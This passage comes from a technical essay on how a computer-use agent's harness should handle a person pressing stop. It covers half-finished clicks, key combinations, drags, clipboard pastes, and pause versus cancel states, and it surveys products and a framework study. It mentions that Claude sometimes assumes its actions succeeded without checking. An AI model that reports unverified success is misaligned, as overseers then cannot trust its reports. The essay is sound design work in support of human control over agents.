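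A background agent still has to release the keys and mouse buttons it has pressed. A window that receives a button press but no release may stay in the middle of a drag, and a program that keeps its own record of modifier keys, like Blender, may continue to treat Alt as pressed. Each entry in the input record must therefore identify the window that received the press, and the harness must send the release to that window. If the window has closed, the harness can delete the entry.

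An agent that is holding keys in three tabs needs to call `input.releaseActions` once for each tab. It should do this before leaving a page because, according to a comment in Mozilla's conformance tests, it isn't yet clear whether moving to another site should reset the input state.

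## Finishing or breaking off short composite actions

Releasing the held keys and buttons makes the computer usable again, but an interrupted action may have events that the harness hasn't sent yet. A double-click, for example, is a composite action made of two clicks, each a press and a release, that open an item only when combined. If the person presses Escape after the first click, the harness can send the second one and then stop, or it can leave the double-click half done.

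In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (December 2025), Feng, Kim and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface patterns that regulators could require. One lets the user interrupt the agent or take over from it. They write that this control depends partly on how the system handles actions already in progress. The system might abort at once or finish the current step, and it may need a safe way to roll back after a takeover. They don't choose between aborting and finishing, and they don't define a step. A step that fills in a whole form could take minutes, and a person who has pressed stop shouldn't have to wait for it. A double-click takes less than a tenth of a second, so finishing it is much easier to justify.

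### Half a double-click

According to Microsoft's *WM_LBUTTONDBLCLK message*, Windows sends a program four messages for a double-click: button down, button up, double-click, button up. The double-click message arrives with the second press, so the program may open a file before the button is released. Before the second press, the program has received an ordinary single click. Windows can't hold that click back because, as Microsoft's *Logical consequences of the way Windows converts single-clicks into double-clicks* points out, there is no way to tell yet whether another will follow.

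Microsoft's *Responding to Mouse Clicks* advises developers to make the double-click continue what the first click began. The Windows file manager works this way, so stopping after the first click only leaves a folder selected, which does no harm. For programs that give the single click and the double-click unrelated meanings, Microsoft's *How to* suggests carrying out the single-click action first and undoing it if a double-click follows. If the agent stops after the first click of an intended double-click, the program will not undo the single-click action.

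Some programs wait until the double-click time has passed before acting on a single click. Windows does this with the menus of taskbar notification icons, because otherwise a second click would close the menu that the first had opened. If an agent stops after the first click of a double-click, that click can therefore take effect about half a second later, and a screenshot taken before then will not show the result.

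The person's next click can also complete the agent's double-click. Windows treats two clicks as a double-click if they are close enough in time and place, and Microsoft's *Implementing higher-order clicks* (2004) reproduces this test in code. If someone stops the agent after its first click and immediately clicks the same file to select it, the file may open instead. After breaking off a double-click on a shared desktop, the harness should wait for the double-click time to pass before it shows "Stopped".

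That time varies between systems and users, so the harness should read the current value and not assume half a second. On Windows, it can do this with GetDoubleClickTime. The Windows default is 500 milliseconds and the maximum is 5,000, according to Microsoft, and the setting applies to every window. GTK, a toolkit that many Linux programs use for their windows and menus, has a default of 400 milliseconds. On a Mac, programs can read the system setting but not override it, according to Apple's *doubleClickInterval*. Ubuntu's *Adjust the double-click speed* recommends a longer time for people who have difficulty pressing the button quickly.

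An agent paused between the two clicks of a double-click has to start the double-click again when it resumes, because the system would count a late second click as a separate single click. In the Windows file manager, two slow clicks on a file's name can start renaming the file, and whatever the agent types next becomes the new name.

A triple-click adds one more point where the agent can stop partway. Windows has no message for triple-clicks, so programs count the clicks themselves. In many text editors, two clicks select a word and three select a paragraph. If the agent stops after two, the word stays selected, and the next letter the person types replaces it.

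### Key combinations

To press Ctrl+S, the harness presses Ctrl, presses S, releases S and releases Ctrl. The program saves the document when S goes down. If the harness stops before that, it only has to release Ctrl. If it stops afterwards, the document is already saving, and the harness only has to release any keys still down.

A stop procedure is dangerous if it releases Ctrl while another part of the harness is still sending Ctrl+S. The application then receives the S without Ctrl and types the letter. If the agent has just selected the whole document with Ctrl+A, that letter replaces all of it. The input layer's `stopped` flag prevents this only for key presses that go through that layer. A harness that has handed the combination to a separate xdotool process must let the process finish, or kill it, before releasing Ctrl.

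If a stop arrives after the agent has pressed Tab in an Alt+Tab combination, the harness should usually finish the combination, because releasing Alt switches windows anyway. On Windows, pressing Escape before releasing Alt cancels the switch, but that sends extra input after the stop, and the person can easily switch back.

Some shortcuts are two key combinations in a row. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, Ctrl+K makes the editor wait for a second key. If the model sends the two parts as separate actions, a harness that checks for a stop request between actions will treat the gap as a safe place to stop, and the person's next keystroke may complete the shortcut and run a command. Few harnesses can recognize every program's shortcuts, so the best they can do is show the person which keys the agent pressed last.

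### Long presses

In a long press, the agent holds the mouse button down until the program responds differently than it would to a click, such as by opening a menu. GTK's default threshold is 500 milliseconds. If the harness releases the button earlier, the program usually treats the press as an ordinary click.

Breaking off a composite action can be worse than finishing it. In Telegram's phone app, a quick tap on the Send button sends the message, while holding the button opens a menu for scheduling it. If an agent controls the app through a phone emulator and the person stops it 200 milliseconds into the hold, an immediate release sends the message that the agent was trying to schedule. The harness therefore has to account for the effects of its own releases as well as the events it has yet to send.

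### Text and the clipboard

Typing is easy to break off because there is a safe point after each character, and half a sentence is usually easy to delete. One exception is an accented letter that takes two keystrokes, first the accent and then the letter. If the agent stops in between, the accent may land on the next letter the person types. The harness should treat the two keystrokes as one character.

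Anthropic's `key` action can press a key up to 100 times, and the harness can likewise stop after any release. It should record how many presses it sent, because the model can't easily tell from a screenshot whether it has pressed Tab seven times or eight.

Some harnesses paste long text because typing it is slow. They usually follow these steps:

1. Save the current contents of the clipboard.
2. Put the agent's text on the clipboard.
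3. Press Ctrl+V.
4. Wait for the program to read the text.
5. Restore the old contents.

A stop after step 2 leaves the agent's text on the clipboard, so the person's next paste inserts it. The harness can then skip the paste and restore the old contents. After step 3 it has to wait before restoring them, because the program may not have read the clipboard yet. If it restores them too early, the program pastes whatever the person copied last, which could be a password. Before restoring anything, the harness should also check that the clipboard still contains the agent's text, in case the person has copied something else.

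### How programmers stop threads

Stopping a thread, a separate line of work inside a program, poses a similar problem. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems, lets one thread request that another end. By default, the second thread keeps running until it reaches a cancellation point, such as a call that waits for input. It then runs the cleanup functions the programmer has registered, starting with the most recent. A harness works in much the same way if it checks the stop flag before each event and, if the flag is set, releases its held inputs in reverse order.

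Java's original `Thread.stop` method ended a thread at whatever point it had reached and released its locks, which keep other threads away from data while it is changing. If the thread was moving money between two accounts, other threads could read balances that didn't add up. `Thread.suspend` paused a thread while it still held its locks. If the thread that was supposed to resume it needed one of those locks, both waited forever. Sun Microsystems, Java's developer at the time, deprecated both in 1998, and Java 20 disabled them in 2023. The recommended replacement is a variable that the thread checks regularly.

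If a harness freezes while holding Ctrl, the person can't use the keyboard properly, much as `Thread.suspend` left other threads waiting for a lock. If it releases the mouse button in the middle of a drag, it exposes a half-finished change, as `Thread.stop` did.

The comparison with threads has limits, mainly because a thread can lock its data until the data is consistent again, and an agent has no such lock on what appears on the screen. A dialog can open between the two clicks of a double-click and receive the second one. Even a harness that tries to finish an action cleanly may therefore fail, and the risk grows with the time it takes to finish.

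POSIX also lets a thread postpone its cancellation indefinitely, which would be unacceptable in a stop control. A program usually cancels a thread for reasons unrelated to the thread's next instruction, whereas a person often stops an agent because of what it is about to do next. Cleanup handlers can restore a value in memory but can't undo an action like sending an email.

### A rule for finishing

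These differences suggest that the harness should finish a composite action only if the remaining time is short and bounded and none of the remaining events can cross a commit point. Otherwise, it should stop at the next safe point.

A reasonable limit is 250 milliseconds, roughly the time a person takes to react to something on the screen, so the agent will usually have finished before the person can respond. When the stop request arrives, the harness should make a fixed list of the remaining events, which the input layer lets through despite the `stopped` flag. The model must not be able to add to this list.

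Telling whether an event can cross a commit point is harder, because the harness may have only the model's request for a double-click at certain coordinates. OpenAI's guidance on confirmation offers a useful starting point, with developers told to ask the user immediately before the agent deletes data, sends or posts something, confirms a payment, or runs newly downloaded software. A harness that does this already has to recognise these moments. It can also query the operating system's accessibility interface, which screen readers use, for the name and type of the item under the pointer.

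The model could also label its own risky actions, but it may label them wrongly if it has misunderstood the page. If the harness can't determine whether the event can cross a commit point, it should assume so. Stopping halfway through a double-click is usually a small nuisance, but completing one on a downloaded installer could start the installation.

The table applies the rule to common composite actions. The durations are illustrative. They are based on xdotool's 12-millisecond gaps, as in the earlier example, and an assumed 50 milliseconds between clicks. The times for the long press and the paste are also assumed.

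| Composite action | Illustrative duration | Safe points | If a stop arrives partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-click | 74 ms | Before the first press, after the last release | Finish, unless the second click could cross a commit point |
| Triple-click | 136 ms | Before the first press, after the last release | Finish if the clicks only select text |
| Key combination | 36 ms | Before the main key, after the last release | Break off before the main key; after it, send the releases |
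| Long press | 600 ms | Before the press, after the full hold | Finish in the last 250 ms; before that, release early unless a click could commit |
| Typed text, 26 characters | 312 ms | After each character | Break off |
| Paste, then restore the clipboard | 250 ms | Before Ctrl+V with the old contents restored, after the final restore | Break off before V goes down, finish after it |
| One key pressed 100 times | 1,200 ms | After each release | Break off |

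The long press on Telegram's Send button needs an exception to the 250-millisecond limit. If releasing the button early could cross a commit point and completing the hold can't, the harness should hold the button until the menu opens. The wait still has a limit, which is 600 milliseconds in this example.

The bound on stop latency shows how much the choice matters. With 20 milliseconds for detection and 10 for release as before, a stop just after the first press of a double-click gives:

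- finish: 20 + 12 + 62 + 10 = 104 ms
- break off: 20 + 12 + 0 + 10 = 42 ms

Finishing adds 62 milliseconds, which the person is unlikely to notice. For the caption in the signed-report example, with the stop just after the first key, the figures are:

- finish: 20 + 12 + 300 + 10 = 342 ms
- break off: 20 + 12 + 12 + 10 = 54 ms

Here the extra time matters less than the final Return, which sends the report. A harness that types 50 characters at a time and checks for a stop only between groups would also send it, because the caption and its Return fit into a single group. The harness should send Return as a separate event and check for a stop just before it.

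Typed text can reach a commit point before the agent presses Return. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, since a web page can read each character as it arrives. Under that definition, an agent may be unable to withdraw even the first digit of a card number once it has typed it.

### When the agent is about to click Send

Suppose the person sees the agent move the pointer to Send and presses Escape because the message is going to the wrong colleague. If the harness hasn't pressed the mouse button yet, its next check prevents the click.

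If the button is already down, only the release remains, due in 12 milliseconds. That is well within the time limit, but the release would send the message, so the rule forbids finishing the click. The ordinary stop procedure would also send the message, because it releases the held button.

The harness should move the pointer off the Send button before releasing. Most on-screen buttons act only if the release lands on them, so people can cancel a click by sliding the pointer away. This doesn't work for a button that acts on the press, and if the press was on a file or a text box, moving the pointer could start a drag or a selection. The harness should therefore do this only when it has confirmed that the pointer is on a button, and it should handle an unfinished drag differently.

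A person will rarely react fast enough to interrupt a short composite action. A harness can move the pointer and complete the click within 24 milliseconds, about a tenth of a person's reaction time. Risky clicks therefore need a delay that gives the person time to stop them. For example, the harness could move the pointer to Send, highlight the button and wait a second before pressing it, ending the wait early if the person stops the agent. This adds a second to each message. Asking for confirmation, as OpenAI advises before anything is sent, takes longer but doesn't depend on quick reactions. Anthropic tells developers who use confirmations to check before each action in a batch, so the prompt would appear after the agent had written the message and before it clicked Send.

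### Whether to finish anything at all

A developer could reasonably decide that, after a stop request, the harness should send nothing except releases for any keys or mouse buttons still held down. This is easier to build and test, and it doesn't depend on predicting what an event will do. If the harness wrongly classifies a double-click as harmless and finishes it, it may open the program the person was trying to keep closed. Exceptions also tend to grow, and a developer who lets the agent finish a double-click may later let it finish filling in a form.

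The argument for finishing is that an immediate halt can have unintended effects, such as turning a long press into a click or leaving the wrong text on the clipboard. The person may not notice these until later. Resuming is also harder when it is unclear whether an interrupted action took effect.

Stopping halfway through a double-click usually means the person has to click again, but a message sent after they pressed stop may be impossible to take back. The harness should therefore halt immediately by default, with a short list of exceptions for actions it can recognise as harmless.

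The exceptions are most useful on a shared desktop, where the person's next click or paste can combine with whatever the agent left behind. If the agent has its own virtual machine and nobody takes over, the model can look at a new screenshot and repeat the double-click. The developer could then set the time limit for clicks to zero, but the harness would still need to handle the clipboard and long presses carefully.

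## Ending and reporting an unfinished drag

A drag is the hardest action to stop because releasing the mouse button, which cleans up after most other actions, usually completes the drag. A drag can also remain unfinished for many seconds if the model presses, moves and releases the mouse in separate actions.

A `left_click_drag` request contains both the start and the end of the drag. When the model drags with separate actions, the harness has only the starting point and the pointer's current position. It can't finish the drag if the model was going to give the destination in a later reply.

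### Kinds of drag

When the agent drags a file, nothing happens to the file until the mouse button is released. The program under the pointer then receives the file. Dragging an email to a folder or a card to another column of a planning board usually works the same way.

A slider's value normally changes as the pointer moves and stays there on release, although some websites apply the new value only on release. Selecting text leaves it highlighted but doesn't change the document. A drawing program puts paint on the canvas throughout the drag. On most current desktops, a window also moves or resizes during the drag.

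The harness can often identify the kind of drag by querying the accessibility interface for the item at the start point, such as a file, a slider or a title bar. This works less well for drawing, because the interface often exposes a canvas as one blank area.

### Five ways to end a drag

The harness can finish the drag at its target, release the button where the pointer is, press Escape and then release, move the pointer back to the start and release, or keep holding the button.

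| Drag | Finish at the target | Release at the pointer | Escape, then release | Return to the start, then release | Keep holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Moves or copies it as planned | Drops it on whatever is underneath | Usually cancels | Usually leaves it where it was | File follows the person's mouse |
| Slider | Sets the planned value | Leaves a value in between | May do nothing or close a dialog | Roughly restores the old value | Value follows the mouse |
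| Text selection | Selects the planned text | Selects part of it | May do nothing or close a dialog | Selects little or nothing | Selection follows the mouse |
| Drawing | Completes the line | Leaves part of the line | Depends on the program | Draws a second line back | Drawing continues |
| Window move or resize | Moves or resizes it as planned | Leaves it partway | Usually restores it | Roughly restores it | Window follows the mouse |

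Finishing a drag at its target avoids a half-done result, but the drop may be what the person wanted to prevent. The 250-millisecond rule for composite actions lets the harness finish a text selection that is nearly complete. The harness shouldn't finish dragging a file onto a chat window or the trash, even if the drag is nearly complete, because the drop could cross a commit point.

Releasing at the pointer is fine for text selections and most sliders and windows, since the person can see the result and correct it. In a drawing program, Ctrl+Z usually removes the partial line. For files, releasing at the pointer is the worst of the four ways to let go, because the file lands wherever the pointer is.

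Dragging the item back to its start point before releasing it works in many programs that ignore Escape, provided the harness has recorded that point. People often don't remember where a drag began. In *Very important feature*, a post on a forum for a web calendar, a user describes forgetting an event's original time in mid-drag, so any release leaves it at the wrong time. Dragging back can also fail. According to SortableJS's *[bug] Can't cancel swap once an item has been hovered over* (2020), a bug report about a library for draggable lists, two items still swap places after the user drags the first one back. If a list of folders has scrolled during the drag, the start point may now be over a different folder.

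Keeping the button down is tolerable only when the agent has its own virtual machine and nobody takes over.

### Why Escape must come before the release

Many Windows programs hand a file drag to a system function, described in Microsoft's *DoDragDrop function (ole2.h)*, that runs until the drag ends. Whenever a key or mouse button changes state, the function calls a method in the source program, where the drag began, and the method returns continue, drop or cancel. After a drop, the target program receives the data, and the source program may then delete the original, as it would for a move. After a cancel, the target program is notified only that the drag has left its window.

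According to Microsoft, the method should return cancel if someone has pressed Escape, and drop if they have released the button that started the drag. The two possible orders therefore give opposite results:

- **Escape, then release:** the method returns cancel, and by the time the button comes up there is no drag left to complete.
- **Release, then Escape:** the method returns drop, the file moves, and the late Escape may close a dialog.

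If the user presses Escape and releases the mouse button before the method runs, the program's own code determines whether the drag ends in a cancel or a drop. Microsoft's *System\Windows\Forms\OLE\DropSource.cs*, part of a toolkit for desktop programs, checks for Escape first, so it cancels the drag.

Browsers follow a similar rule for their built-in drag-and-drop. Under WHATWG's *Drag and drop*, part of the HTML standard, Escape makes the drag fail. The page receives no `drop` event, and the `dragend` event that follows has a `dropEffect` of "none". Releasing the mouse button over a place that accepts no drop has the same result, but the harness usually can't identify such places in advance.

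The harness has to send this Escape itself, marked as its own, because it consumes the one the person presses to stop the agent.

The harness should release any modifier keys before pressing Escape, because Ctrl+Escape opens the Start menu on Windows. This reverses the usual release order, but it also helps if the program ignores Escape and the harness drops the file back in its original folder. With Ctrl released, the drop is a move, which changes nothing, whereas a copy would create a duplicate.

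The harness should also release Escape before it releases the mouse button. In Telerik's web toolkit, the *dragcancel* event fires only when Escape is released.

One press of Escape is enough to cancel a drag. In Blender, a single press used to cancel a file drag and also close the file dialog where the drag had started, as Eisel (2023) explained in *UI* when fixing the problem. In a program that handles the first press correctly, a second press could still close the dialog.

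Right-clicking is less dependable than Escape. According to a test in web-platform-tests, the browser makers' shared suite, a right-click should cancel a drag on Windows and on the Linux desktop KDE, but not on a Mac or on the Linux desktop GNOME.

Even after a successful cancel, releasing the mouse button can have an effect. Salt (2006), in *Cancel window move/resize*, described dragging a window with the middle button on Xfce, also a Linux desktop, and cancelling with Escape. If the pointer was then over a terminal, releasing the button pasted text into it. The left button is less risky because a release without a press rarely counts as a click.

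### Drags that ignore Escape

A program can implement dragging itself instead of using the system's drag-and-drop. A web page, for example, can record where the mouse button goes down, redraw the item as the pointer moves, and save its new position when the button comes up. The browser handles these as ordinary mouse events, so it has no drag to cancel. Escape reaches the page as an ordinary key press and does nothing unless the page's developer has written code for it.

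Developers have had to add that code for decades. CodeGuru's *Using ESC to cancel drag and drop* (1998) shows how to do it for a tree of items in a Windows program. A recent code change, GitLab's *Allow cancelling of list item drag operations with Esc*, adds a plugin that does the same for lists on web pages. Ted (2022) reports in *TreeList Drag and Drop should cancel when 'Esc' is pressed* that pressing Escape during a drag did nothing in a commercial web component.

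Worse, Escape can complete the drag. Esri's *[List and List Item] Cancel drag reorder on ESC*, a report about a set of web components, describes a list in which pressing Escape saves the new order instead of restoring the old one. Neither pressing Escape nor returning to the start would reliably cancel the drag in that list, so the harness has to check the result.

Desktop windows also vary in whether Escape cancels a drag. In the discussion of Bacher (2003), *can't revert/undo drags/resizes by hitting escape*, a developer explained that GNOME's window manager didn't receive Escape during mouse-only moves because it hadn't taken control of the keyboard. The 2006 fix made Escape put the window back. In *escape doesn't cancel main window resizing using triangle in lower-right corner*, danielbarclay.oss reported that on older versions of Windows, Escape cancelled a resize from a browser window's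 frame but not from the small triangle in its corner.

In a browser, the harness can check for a built-in drag before it relies on Escape. `dragstart` is a better signal of one than `pointercancel`. The page receives `dragstart` first. Unless the page cancels that event, the browser then sends `pointercancel` and withholds ordinary mouse and keyboard events until the drag ends. Here, `pointercancel` means that the browser has taken over the pointer and the drag is going ahead, so a harness that treated it as a cancelled drag would release the button and drop the item. The event may also arrive late. A comment in W3C's *[pointerevents] Clarify drag and drop events* reports it arriving after the drag instead of at the start.

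Accessibility rules give some support for returning a dragged item to where it started. Criterion 2.5.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) aims to help people who press or touch things by accident. One way to meet it is to complete an action only on release and let people cancel it before then or undo it afterwards. For a drag, W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.2 Pointer Cancellation (Level A)* suggests returning the item to its original place or releasing it somewhere that isn't a valid destination.

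W3C's *Technique G210* adds a confirmation or an undo command as alternatives, and any one of these is enough. The Escape key isn't on the list, so a page can follow the technique and still ignore that key. One example is a planning board with no free space outside its columns, where users can reverse a move only by dropping the card and dragging it back. The criterion covers web pages, not the browser or the operating system, so it guarantees nothing about a desktop file manager.

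### A procedure for file drags

Since the harness often can't tell whether Escape has worked, it should combine Escape with a return to the start:

1. Stop moving the pointer and record its position.
2. Release any modifier keys.
3. Press and release Escape once.
4. Move the pointer back to the start point.
5. Wait for the program to register the move.
6. Release the mouse button.
7. Take a new screenshot and check where the item is.

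If Escape has already cancelled the drag, the movement in step 4 normally does nothing.

The wait in step 5 matters most in browsers. The HTML standard tells them to update the drop target every 350 milliseconds, give or take 200. A harness that moved the pointer off a folder and released the button 12 milliseconds later could therefore still drop the item on that folder. Many browsers probably update faster, but 550 milliseconds covers the longest interval the standard allows. With the earlier assumptions, and 12 milliseconds each for the Escape press and the move back, the latency is:

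20 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 550 + 10 = 616 ms

For a desktop program, a 50-millisecond wait would bring the total down to 116. The person will notice the longer delay, which is one reason to show "Stopping: ending a drag" on screen.

If the agent has pressed the button but hardly moved the pointer, the drag may not have begun. The web library dnd kit lets developers set how many pixels the pointer must move before a drag starts. Releasing the button before then is an ordinary click, so the harness should skip Escape and treat the release as a click.

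To end a window drag, the harness only needs to press Escape and release the mouse button. For sliders and text selections, it should release the button at the pointer's current position without pressing Escape. It should do the same for drawings and let the person decide whether to undo the line. If the harness can't identify the kind of drag, the file procedure is safer. That procedure may close a dialog or add a stray line to a drawing, but people will notice either sooner than a file in the wrong folder.

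### A file stopped over the wrong folder

Suppose the agent is dragging `scan-0412.pdf` from an open Downloads window to the Archive folder on the desktop. The file starts at (700, 300) and Archive is at (200, 600). The drag follows a straight line and would take two seconds, but the person presses stop after 1.2 seconds, when the pointer is at (400, 480). A third folder, Client share, is at that point, and it syncs with a client's computer. All three folders are on the same disk and the agent is holding no modifier keys, so a drop would move the file.

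| Ending | Where the file goes |
|---|---|
| Finish at (200, 600) | To Archive, 0.8 seconds after the stop |
| Release at (400, 480) | To Client share, where it starts syncing |
| Escape, then release | Stays in Downloads |
| Return to (700, 300), then release | Stays in Downloads, unless the window has scrolled |
| Keep holding | Wherever the person's next click drops it |

Finishing the drag would be right only if the person had no objection to the move, and 0.8 seconds is well over the limit anyway. Releasing at the pointer is the harmful choice because it sends the client a document that neither the person nor the model meant to share. Pressing Escape afterwards wouldn't undo this, and although Ctrl+Z might return the file to Downloads, the client may already have opened it.

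### What to report

The person and the model both need to know how the drag ended. For the example above, using the combined procedure, the entry in the pause report could look like this:

```
Action:         left_click_drag, stopped by the user
Start point:    (700, 300), Downloads
Intended end:   (200, 600), Archive
Last position:  (400, 480), over Client share
Object:         scan-0412.pdf
Modifiers held: none
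How it ended:   Escape at (400, 480), button released at (700, 300)
Result checked: yes, on a new screenshot; file still in Downloads
```

Coordinates should use the pixels of the screenshots the model receives, which may be smaller than the real screen. The last position shows where to look if the cancel failed. The modifier keys show whether a drop would have moved or copied the file. If the agent was holding Ctrl to make a copy, the original would still be in Downloads whether or not the cancel worked, so someone would have to look inside Client share.

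If the harness can't determine the object or the intended end point, it should write "unknown" rather than a guess. The last field should read "no" until the model, the person or an accessibility query has confirmed where the file is. Taking a screenshot doesn't confirm this by itself.

For a drag within a browser, `dragend` is useful evidence but doesn't replace the check. A `dropEffect` of "none" normally means that the drag was cancelled, but fb+mozdev reported in *dropEffect is always NONE for cross-app drag* that Firefox gave "none" for every drag into another program. Under the HTML standard, `dropEffect` can also be "none" after a page has run its own code on a drop, if that code doesn't cancel the `drop` event.

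Reporting the drag only as "failed" can lead the model to repeat it. If the file had landed in Client share, the next file in Downloads might have moved up to (700, 300), and the agent would drag that one to Archive. Two files would be in the wrong place, and the client would still have the first.

Reporting the drag as "done" can be worse. If Escape cancelled the scan's move out of Downloads and the model then empties that folder, the agent deletes the only copy. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, so the model may not catch the mistake.

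A harness can return a misleading "done" even when its code works correctly. The `mouse-up` command in agent-desktop returns `ok: true`, `released: true` and the coordinates. These would all be correct after a drop on Client share, but they confirm only that the button came up, not where the file went. With Anthropic's toolset, the harness should mark the stopped drag as an error and put the full entry in the error text, so that the model gets the details with the failure.

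## Pause and cancel as two separate commands

When a person presses stop, the harness ends any drag, releases the keys and buttons it is holding and sends no further input. It does this whether the person wants a short break or an end to the task. These cases differ in what the agent may do afterwards, so the person needs two commands.

### What each command promises

A pause keeps the task, the model's conversation history, and the windows, tabs and files as the agent left them. After a cancel, the person still has the files and windows and should get a log of what happened, but the agent can't resume the task.

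Some products already treat pause and cancel as separate commands. In Browser Use's *resume task*, the documentation for a browser-automation service, a task can continue from where it was if it was paused, but not if it was stopped. Restate's *a remote control for your agents* describes a cancelled run as ending in a final failed state, and recommends a pause when someone needs time to fix a fault.

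"Paused" is still vague when an agent is doing several things at once. In *Add pause and resume controls for an agent mid-task*, a GitHub issue for Browser Use's desktop app, Cheggin asked for a definition that covers browser automation, subprocesses, streaming output, queued tool calls and the session's status. The table gives one possible definition for each of these and adds approval requests.

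| Part of the agent | Pause | Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | Release held inputs, send nothing more | The same |
| A partly generated reply | Discard | Discard |
| Queued actions | Keep as a record, but don't run them blindly on resume | Discard |
| Shell commands and other subprocesses | Let short ones finish, list the rest as still running | End them, by force if necessary |
| Open approval requests | Disable, then ask again after the resume | Close |
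| Status on screen | "Pausing", then "Paused" | "Cancelling", then "Cancelled" |

Designers can easily overlook approval requests that are still pending. Suppose the agent asks to send the signed report, and the person cancels the task instead of answering. If the request stays on the screen, clicking Approve ten minutes later could still send the report. If the person pauses the task and edits the message, an approval of the old version shouldn't cover the new one.

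*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for harness developers, requires a stop to withdraw every open approval request, prevent new tool calls and model requests once the harness has accepted the stop, and stop the agent's helpers too. The harness it describes has tests for all three requirements, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. An occasional failure like this may well come from a race between the stop and another part of the harness, so developers should run such tests many times.

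### The states and the allowed moves

The harness can keep track of the two commands with six states:

```
running     ->  pausing, cancelling
pausing     ->  paused, cancelling
paused      ->  resuming, cancelling
resuming    ->  running, pausing, cancelling
cancelling  ->  cancelled
cancelled   ->  (nothing)
```

The harness enters "paused" or "cancelled" only when no key or mouse button is still held down, as with the "Stopped" message. While resuming, it inspects the workspace again, and the agent can't send input yet. A task that finishes normally moves from "running" to a separate end state.

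If a person presses cancel while the harness is still pausing, the harness should finish the pause procedure and then go to "cancelled" instead of "paused". For example, if the harness is moving a dragged file back to its start point and releases the mouse button as soon as cancel is pressed, the file drops on whatever folder is under the pointer.

A second press of the stop key should have no further effect. If it cancelled the task, a user who pressed the key twice in a panic would end the task. If it resumed the task, two quick presses would stop the agent and start it again. The forced stop for a frozen harness therefore needs its own gesture, such as holding Escape for two seconds.

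The harness should also save its state to disk at every change. If it crashes while running or pausing, it should restart as paused, once the watchdog has released any held inputs. If it crashes while cancelling, it should finish cancelling when it restarts. It should never restart as running, because the person may have killed it on purpose.

### How existing products divide the work

The closest comparisons are coding agents and services that run agents on remote computers. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, has two keys for stopping. Claude Code has a stop button and also accepts corrections while it works. H Company's *Pause a session* documents the call that pauses one of the company's online computer-use agents. OpenHands' *Pause and Resume* documents the same function in a developer toolkit for building software agents.

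| Control | Running work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, Esc | A second press within half a second cancels it | The session stays open |
| Copilot CLI, Ctrl+C | One press cancels it | The session stays open, but another press within two seconds exits |
| Claude Code, stop button | Stops immediately | The session stays open |
| Claude Code, typed correction | The current action finishes | Claude adjusts its next step |
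| H Company, pause call | Stops some time after the call returns | A resume continues from the same point |
| OpenHands, `pause()` | The run ends its thread | `run()` continues, with any new message |

The Copilot CLI rows apply when no prompts are queued. Otherwise, Ctrl+C first removes the queued prompts one at a time, so with three in the queue, the running operation continues until the fourth press. That order would be wrong for a screen agent, because the person is usually reacting to what is happening on the screen, not to the queued prompts.

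The effect of Esc in Copilot CLI also depends on what is on the screen. If a permission dialog is open, one press denies that request and the agent keeps working. If the agent has just finished, two presses open a list of earlier points to return to. GitHub presents Esc as the key for gradual intervention and Ctrl+C as the hard stop. This makes sense in a terminal, where programmers can review changes before using them, but when an agent is moving the pointer, one press of Esc should stop it rather than show a reminder to press again.

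H Company's pause call returns the code 202, which means that the server has accepted the request, not that the agent has stopped. A program that shows "Paused" when it receives this code may be wrong for as long as the current action lasts. It should show "Pausing" until the session's status changes. The call fails with code 409 if the session has finished or is still queued. A queued agent may start a moment later, so the program has to check for this error and send the pause again.

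OpenHands has two code examples that differ in how long they wait after requesting a pause. The short one calls `pause()`, waits five seconds and continues. The longer one waits for the agent's thread to end, however long that takes, which is safer to copy. It then sends the paused agent a message to stop writing numbers to `countdown.txt` and create `hello.txt` instead. The agent keeps its conversation and gets a new goal, but the message doesn't include an instruction to remove the unfinished file.

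*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends this kind of redirection and a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down to terminating it. For a screen agent, redirection works best after a pause, since a correction typed during a batch may arrive after the mistake. Skyvern's *monitor a run* describes a browser agent whose Take Control button combines a pause with a takeover.

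### One button or two

With separate Pause and Cancel buttons, a person who knows what they want needs only one click. But they have to choose between them while the agent is doing something wrong, and an accidental cancel does far more harm than an accidental pause.

Accidental cancels can waste a lot of time even when they are rare. If one stop in 50 is an accidental cancel that loses 20 minutes of work, the average loss is 24 seconds per stop. Having to pause before cancelling adds perhaps two seconds, and only for people who want to cancel.

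The main argument against a single button is that people may think the task is over when it is only paused. They might close the laptop and leave the agent with a half-filled form and an open login. A one-word label such as "Stopped" encourages this misunderstanding. "Paused: the agent can continue when you choose" is clearer. The harness should also never resume a paused task by itself.

People may also think everything has stopped when something is still running. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines the legal side of interrupting agents, lists the places where someone can intervene and what each intervention misses. If the provider stops the model from generating, the harness may still carry out instructions already received. Similarly, pausing the mouse and keyboard may not stop a download or shell command that the agent has already started.

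On balance, a screen agent should have one prominent stop control that pauses it. Once the agent has paused, the screen can offer Resume and Cancel and list anything still running. Separate Pause and Cancel buttons are reasonable when the agent works in a disposable virtual machine and the task is easy to start again.

### What happens to other work after a stop

In July 2026 Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, published a preprint on whether agent frameworks keep the promises that their stop commands seem to make. A framework is a library that handles the agent loop, tool calls and approvals for the developer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four clauses about a run's effects, such as an email or a payment:

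- **B1, approval:** no effect that the pause should hold back happens before the person has decided.
- **B2, rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
- **B3, resume:** each effect happens at most once.
- **B4, cancel or timeout:** no further effect happens after the caller, meaning whoever requested the stop, has learned that the run has stopped.

An effect counts as having happened once it reaches its commit point. Khan derived the clauses from the commands' names and the frameworks' documentation, so a violation is behavior developers wouldn't expect, but not necessarily a bug.

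Khan first tested six frameworks without an AI model, so the outcome didn't depend on what a model happened to request. Each test is a small workflow in which ordinary functions stand in for the agent's tools and write to a log when an effect would happen. Khan defined a violation in advance, then paused, rejected, cancelled or timed out the workflow and read the log. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

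| Does it happen? | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
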